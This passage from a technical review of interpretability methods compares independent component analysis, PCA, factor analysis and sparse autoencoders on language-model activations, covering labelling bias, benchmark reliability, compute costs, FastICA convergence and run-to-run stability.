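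Matching the SAEs is also a good result for ICA, because the SAEs offered tens of thousands of features to choose from, while a full set of ICA components for GPT-2 Small has 1,536 candidates, counting both sides of each component.

On TPP, Liu and Han compared ICA only with the public SAEs. ICA scored higher when they removed a small or medium number of components. When they removed many, the SAEs became competitive and sometimes scored higher.

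The size of the dictionary could explain much of this pattern. Fifty components are 6.5 per cent of a full set for GPT-2 Small, but 0.3 per cent of an SAE with 16,384 features. If an SAE divides the topic of world affairs into separate features for elections, wars and treaties, removing a few of them leaves most of the topic in place. PCA gives as few components as ICA, so testing it would have shown whether the advantage comes from ICA's axes or from having fewer components. It would also help to compare the methods when they change the activation by the same amount.

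Liu and Han also tested whether ICA and SAEs find the same directions. For each ICA component, they found the SAE direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most components had a moderately similar SAE direction. Among the audited components from GPT-2 Small, the lowest similarity was 0.10, the median was 0.44 and the highest was 0.75. A random direction in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15 to the nearest of tens of thousands of random directions, so the weakest match is no better than chance.

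The SAE features closest to an ICA component usually responded to the same text as the component, but their published labels sometimes differed from the annotators' labels. One SAE feature in Gemma was labelled as being about positive affirmation and encouragement, while the annotators had labelled the corresponding ICA component "female-centered narrative". Liu and Han tested the feature on a sentence about a woman who likes books, travel, beauty and cheese, and its activation was 99.5. The activation was 77.0 when they changed the woman to a man, and 40.75 for a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games.

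They conclude that the feature is closer to a gendered narrative. But the largest drop came from changing the interests, not the person's gender, so this label may also be incomplete. They treat all such labels as working hypotheses.

### Why heavy-tailed components are easier to label

To label a component, annotators usually start with the inputs that have the most extreme scores. This works well when the component is near zero on most tokens and large on a few. Suppose a component is 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest. In a sample of a million tokens, the thousand tokens that score 1 account for 99.9 per cent of its variance. If the scores were Gaussian instead, the thousand most extreme tokens would account for only about 1.3 per cent. A label based on the extreme tokens therefore describes nearly all of the sparse component's behaviour but may miss almost everything about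 the Gaussian one.

A component that responds to the word "after" is easy to recognize from a list of examples, but one that depends on something several sentences earlier is harder to recognize because the relevant text may not be visible near the target token. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a component needs by running the language model on the target token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to 11, until the component was again among the 15 strongest with its original sign. Components with higher excess kurtosis tended to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three language models.

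This could explain why SAE features with higher kurtosis received better automated explanation scores, a result that Liu and Han attribute to Cunningham and colleagues. It also means that any test based on top examples is biased toward high-kurtosis components. FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, which in language-model activations are mostly heavy-tailed, so its components should do well on such tests even if they are no closer to the variables of a structured model than other directions.

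A real variable need not have heavy tails. The beliefs in Shai and colleagues' small transformers vary continuously, and in the simplified three-state example they had negative excess kurtosis. An annotator who looked only at the extremes would struggle to describe such a variable. The formality of a text or the brightness of a picture might be similarly hard to describe.

Conversely, a heavy-tailed component can reflect a pattern in the input that the network makes little use of. The word "after", for example, can be identified from the input tokens before the network runs, and more than a third of the audited components had labels about single words. Fitting ICA to an untrained transformer would show how many readable components appear without learning. Klindt and colleagues' result for untrained vision networks suggests that the number might not be small.

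Sparse probing is less prone to this bias, because it tests concepts chosen in advance and counts every example equally. But the concepts in standard data sets are mostly categories, such as an article's topic or a person's profession. Components that are active for particular categories are likely to do better on these than on continuous variables.

### How reliable are the benchmark scores?

Liu and Han took sparse probing and TPP from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines whether SAEBench's scores are repeatable and whether they measure quality. Chanin first ran the tests five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. The smallest reliable difference in the table is how far apart the scores of two single runs must be before the gap is unlikely to be noise.

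| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With 50 features removed, the smallest reliable TPP difference is almost as large as the score itself, and this is the range in which ICA did better than the SAEs. However, Liu and Han averaged over two data sets and several layers and found the same pattern in three language models, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

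It is harder to answer Chanin's doubts about what TPP measures. He trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations made from 16,384 known features, and compared each SAE's benchmark scores with how closely its directions matched the true ones. The rank correlation between TPP scores and this match was −0.03 with ten features removed, which made the test useless for finding the better SAEs, but it rose to 0.60 with 500 removed. TPP was also correlated with quality, at 0.42 to 0.75, when Chanin tested it on rarer features that the SAEs were too small to track, although a good test should show no correlation for those features.

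On SAEs for a real language model, TPP scores with 50 or more features removed fell during training, as though training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using TPP. Liu and Han acknowledge his criticism and say their TPP results should be read alongside the other evidence.

Sparse probing did much better. For single features that the SAEs could track, its correlation with true quality was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on k. It was less useful for ranking good SAEs, because nearly all of them exceeded 99 per cent accuracy with 16 features. A variant with 113 data sets was the most reliable test overall, but it still separated similar SAEs poorly.

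Chanin tested only SAEs, so it is unclear how far his results apply to ICA and PCA. Still, they suggest that ICA's advantage over PCA in sparse probing deserves more weight than its advantage over SAEs in TPP.

Even a reliable metric may be easy to score well on. Chanin cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that dictionaries of random features matched trained SAEs on automated explanation scores, sparse probing and causal editing. He also cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept may therefore not need a decomposition to detect it. Decompositions are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label, but sparse probing and TPP do not test this use.

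### Testing factor analysis in the same way

Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Liu and Han tested factor analysis, and the vision comparisons also omitted it. The nearest evidence is Shafran and colleagues' interchange interventions and labels, but these apply to a mixture with many regions, not to a single factor analysis of a whole layer.

A labelling study that adds ordinary factor analysis would also need to control for rotation, which factor analysis leaves arbitrary. Otherwise, poor labels could mean either that the factors span the wrong subspace or that the fitting algorithm happened to stop at unhelpful axes. One could separate these possibilities by fitting PCA and factor analysis with the same number of components and applying the same ICA rotation to both sets of scores. Any remaining difference would come from how the two methods handle private noise.

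Annotators could then label these components in shuffled order, without knowing which method produced each one. To reduce the advantage of heavy tails, they should see examples from the whole range of scores, and a second group should use the labels to predict scores on new text.

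## Speed, memory and stability

A labelling study of this kind would have to fit all three methods to the same layer, and ICA would take almost all of the computing time. PCA and factor analysis need only the covariance matrix, which takes one pass over the activations to compute. ICA finds non-Gaussian directions, which the covariance matrix can't identify, so it has to process the activations again at every iteration.

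### The cost of one layer

GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates per activation, and the one million activations that Liu and Han collected from each layer take up about 3 GB. To compute the covariance matrix, a program multiplies each coordinate of an activation by every coordinate of the same activation, which takes 10⁶ × 768² or about 5.9 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds. The matrix takes up only 2.4 MB however many activations go into it, and the program can discard each activation after adding its contribution to the running totals.

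Finding the eigenvectors for PCA adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation for the covariance pass. Factor analysis takes many rounds of EM, but each round is fast because EM can get every average it needs from Σ. For example, the average of xẑᵀ is Σβᵀ. With 50 factors, a round takes about 3 × 10⁷ multiply-adds, so even 1,000 rounds add only 5 per cent to the computation for the covariance pass.

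A full ICA iteration computes 768 scores for every activation, then averages the activations with weights that depend on those scores. Each step takes as much computation as a covariance pass, so an iteration takes about 1.2 × 10¹² multiply-adds. Liu and Han's method took 2,741 iterations for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an average of 228 per layer. At that average, one layer would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds, or roughly 450 covariance passes.

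ICA can't avoid this by summarizing the data first. With the kurtosis contrast, the summary would need the average product of every set of four coordinates. There are 14.6 billion such averages, which would take up 58 GB, nearly 20 times as much as the data.

These estimates leave out the time needed to move data and smaller terms, such as the step that makes the directions perpendicular again. ICA on one layer is still feasible. An A100, a common data-centre GPU, can do about 10¹³ multiply-adds per second in 32-bit arithmetic, so the fit would take half a minute at full speed and probably a few minutes in practice.

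Collecting the activations also takes compute. GPT-2 Small has about 85 million weights outside its embeddings and uses each of them once per token, so running it on a million tokens takes at least 8.5 × 10¹³ multiply-adds. One such run supplies the activations for all 12 layers. Computing covariance matrices for every layer adds about 8 per cent to that total, whereas ICA on every layer takes about 38 times as much compute as the run itself. The difference in compute between PCA and factor analysis is therefore no reason to choose one over the other.

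ICA takes much less computation when the dimension is reduced first, as in the combined method described earlier, which applies ICA to factor scores. With 50 factors, each ICA iteration takes 5 × 10⁹ multiply-adds, and 228 iterations take about as much computation as two covariance passes.

### Why FastICA stalls on language models

FastICA normally stops when an update barely changes any of the directions. Liu and Han used a threshold of 0.0001, which in standard FastICA programs means that no direction turned more than about 0.8 degrees. On one million raw activations per layer, only two of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers met this condition within the iteration limit. A few slow or oscillating directions are enough to keep a layer from meeting the condition, even if the other 760 or so have settled.

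Liu and Han's first change was to divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening. Language models produce a few activations that are far longer than the rest, and an activation's weight in the covariance matrix grows with the square of its length. If one activation in 1,000 is 50 times as long as the others, it counts 2,500 times as much, and such activations account for 71 per cent of the total squared length. After normalization they account for 0.1 per cent. Liu and Han were surprised by how much this helped, and they support it with intuitions from earlier work rather than a derivation.

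The second change was to accept a layer that failed the stricter test if 95 per cent of its components had settled. The table shows how many of the 12 layers passed under each combination.

| Activations per layer | Raw, all settled | Normalized, all settled | Raw, 95% settled | Normalized, 95% settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
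| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes together raised the number of accepted layers from two to ten. The second change improves the result but also relaxes the standard, so a layer with 768 components can pass while up to 38 of them are still moving. By the original standard, the number of accepted layers rose from two to eight. Liu and Han keep the components that are still moving but flag them as unstable, and they drew only converged components for their labelling audit.

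The gain also depends on the sample. With 100,000 activations, normalization did not change the number of accepted layers, and the relaxed rule added two. Raw activations passed in seven layers with 100,000 activations but in only two with 1,000,000, so convergence seems rather erratic.

The reported reduction in iterations, from 3,492 to 2,741, is probably too large. Liu and Han apply the relaxed rule only after a run has used up its iterations without meeting the strict one, so the relaxed rule should not reduce the total. Yet for normalized activations, the total falls from 3,107 to 2,741 when they allow it. They may have stopped counting when 95 per cent of the components had settled. With 3,107 iterations, each layer would need about 520 covariance passes on average instead of 450.

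For layers that still failed, the third change was to halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. Each halving cuts the computation per iteration to about a quarter. However, standard FastICA reduces the number of components by keeping only the largest principal components, so variance determines which features ICA can find. An edit made with the reduced set also can't reconstruct the part of the activation that those components don't capture.

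Normalization also has a drawback, because it discards the activation's length. If activations are a linear mixture of hidden variables, normalized activations generally are not, since each variable is divided by a length that depends on all the others. For example, adding an elephant to a picture would slightly reduce the score of everything else in it. The first premise of the argument for factor analysis is therefore no longer exactly true of the data ICA receives, although Liu and Han's later tests suggest the components remain useful.

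Developers of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) deal with the same outliers. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the public SAEs for Gemma and Llama exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and those for Qwen filter out large-norm activations. Comparisons between ICA and SAEs may therefore also reflect differences in how researchers prepared the data.

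Slow convergence is also why Cunningham and colleagues fitted ICA to less data than PCA in their 2023 comparison. They could update PCA as the data arrived. Their ICA program ran on a CPU instead of a GPU, according to Liu and Han.

### Convergence with too little data

A run can converge on meaningless directions. In Liu and Han's table, normalized activations passed the strict test in more layers with 1,000 activations than with a million. With 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, almost every activation has a direction along which it stands out from all the rest. After whitening, it scores about 28 standard deviations along this direction, which accounts for 77 per cent of the variance along it and gives an excess kurtosis of nearly 600. FastICA would tend to converge on such directions, though they describe single tokens rather than features.

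In this way, one typical activation can produce an excess kurtosis of about 768² divided by the number of activations, which is 5.9 for 100,000 activations and 0.6 for a million. Many of the components that Liu and Han's annotators labelled with high confidence had an excess kurtosis between 10 and 100, so a million activations seem to be enough for those. Fitting ICA to 100,000 activations instead would reduce the computation per iteration by a factor of ten, but weaker components would be harder to distinguish from chance patterns in the sample.

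### Mixtures and sparse autoencoders

Methods that return more components than the activation has coordinates need more computation and usually far more data. Shafran and colleagues trained each of their large mixtures of factor analyzers on 100 million activations. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so a mixture with 8,000 regions and ten factors per region has 8,000 centres and 80,000 loading vectors, or about 200 million parameters.

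The table gives rough computing requirements for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The ICA row assumes 228 iterations, as for GPT-2 Small. The rows for the mixture and the SAE count one forward computation per activation, and the gradients needed for training would multiply the amount of computation by two or three.

| Method | Activations | Size of the data | Multiply-adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance matrix, for PCA or FA | 1 million | 9 GB | 5 × 10¹² |
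| ICA, 2,304 components | 1 million | 9 GB | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Mixture, 8,000 regions | 100 million | 0.9 TB | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| SAE, 16,384 features | 4 billion | 37 TB | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

ICA uses less compute than the SAE in this comparison only because it uses 4,000 times fewer activations; it needs about 30 times as much compute per activation. If an SAE could learn equally good features from a few million activations, ICA's advantage would disappear, so a fair comparison should vary the amount of data for both.

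The SAE row uses the training data of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Training them all took over 20 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the computation at about 15 per cent of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. For a later collection covering the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters.

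These totals cover many layers and several language models, so they are a poor guide to the resources needed to study one layer. Lieberum and colleagues report that an SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion activations take about a day. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports that training an SAE on a language model takes about 24 hours on a single A100.

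Storage can be as much of an obstacle as computation. Eight billion activations from one site in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes, while their covariance matrix would take up 51 MB. *Llama Scope* (2024) avoids storing activations by generating them during training, which makes it possible to train SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100. But researchers who want several SAEs of different sizes for the same site have to generate the same activations again. ICA, which rereads its data hundreds of times, would be very slow with this approach unless the sample were small enough to store.

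Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the mixture is worth the extra resources it needs on the interchange-intervention tasks. They fitted a single factor analysis with as many factors as one region of the mixture. It matched the mixture on the city variables, but on multiple choice it reached only 35 per cent in both language models, compared with 80 and 71 per cent for the mixture.

The test with centres alone had suggested that clustering gave the mixture its advantage over PCA, but on cities a single factor analysis, which has no clusters, did as well as the mixture. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary factor analysis can isolate a causal variable better than PCA, although the PCA scores come from another team's runs. On multiple choice, PCA scored 78 and 74 per cent and the single factor analysis did far worse, perhaps partly because it had at most 50 factors.

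### Would a second run find the same components?

Labels are only useful to other researchers if they can obtain the same components. Given the same activations, PCA returns the same components every time, apart from their signs, unless two eigenvalues are nearly equal. With a new sample of n activations, two components with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂ typically mix by an angle, in radians, of about

√(λ₁λ₂/n) / |λ₁ − λ₂|

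if the data are Gaussian. With a million activations and eigenvalues that differ by 1 per cent, this is 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. If they differ by 0.1 per cent, the formula gives a whole radian, so the two axes are essentially arbitrary, though the plane they span may be stable. Near-ties are likely among hundreds of components. If 768 eigenvalues covered a factor of 1,000 in equal ratios, each would differ from the next by only 0.9 per cent.

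Factor analysis has the arbitrary rotation and two further problems. Its likelihood can have several local maxima, so different starting values can lead to different subspaces as well as different axes. The fit can also give a coordinate a noise variance of zero. Suppose three coordinates each have variance 1, with covariances of 0.9 between the first and second, 0.8 between the first and third, and 0.6 between the second and third. With one factor, the first coordinate's squared loading would have to be

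0.9 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.2

This is more than the coordinate's variance, so its noise variance would have to be −0.2. The best permitted fit sets the noise variance to zero, which makes the factor identical to the first coordinate. An investigator might then mistake a single coordinate for a variable that all three share. Noise variances close to zero are a warning that the model has too many factors or does not suit the data.

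Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a mixture's starting centres. Training took 38,880 steps from fully random centres, 28,008 from K-means centres and 26,136 from randomly chosen activations. K-means gave the best likelihood. The final centres were on average 108 units apart with K-means, 72 with fully random centres and 144 with randomly chosen activations. The starting point therefore affects which regions the mixture finds, but these figures do not measure how many regions two runs would share.

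ICA can also find different components from different starting directions, because the contrast function can have several local optima on real data. Liu and Han's convergence tests show whether one run converges, which does not guarantee that a second run would find the same components. Near-Gaussian components are the most likely to change between runs, because the contrast function hardly varies as their axes rotate. They also seem to be the hardest to interpret. Six of the eight components that Liu and Han's annotators could not label had an excess kurtosis between −1.1 and 1.2.

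One precaution is to run ICA from several starting points and keep only the components that recur. Two components should count as a match only if their cosine similarity in the whitened space is well above 0.12, which is about what the best match among 768 random directions would reach. Each extra run adds about 450 covariance passes of computation. Liu and Han released their fitted components along with the labels, so others can use the same axes, but a new fit might not find them.

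The table compares the three methods on one million activations from a layer of GPT-2 Small.

| | PCA | Factor analysis | ICA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | One covariance pass | One covariance pass, plus 3 × 10⁷ multiply-adds per round with 50 factors | About 450 covariance passes |
| Number of components | Up to 768 | Up to 729 | Up to 768, fewer in layers that fail to converge |
| Uniqueness | Unique up to sign if the eigenvalues differ | Only the subspace, since the rotation is arbitrary | Unique up to order, sign and scale if the variables are independent and at most one is Gaussian |
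| Main failure | Mixes variables whose directions are not perpendicular or whose variances are similar | Finds the wrong subspace if the leftover variation is not private to single coordinates | Fails to converge, or returns different components from different starting points |
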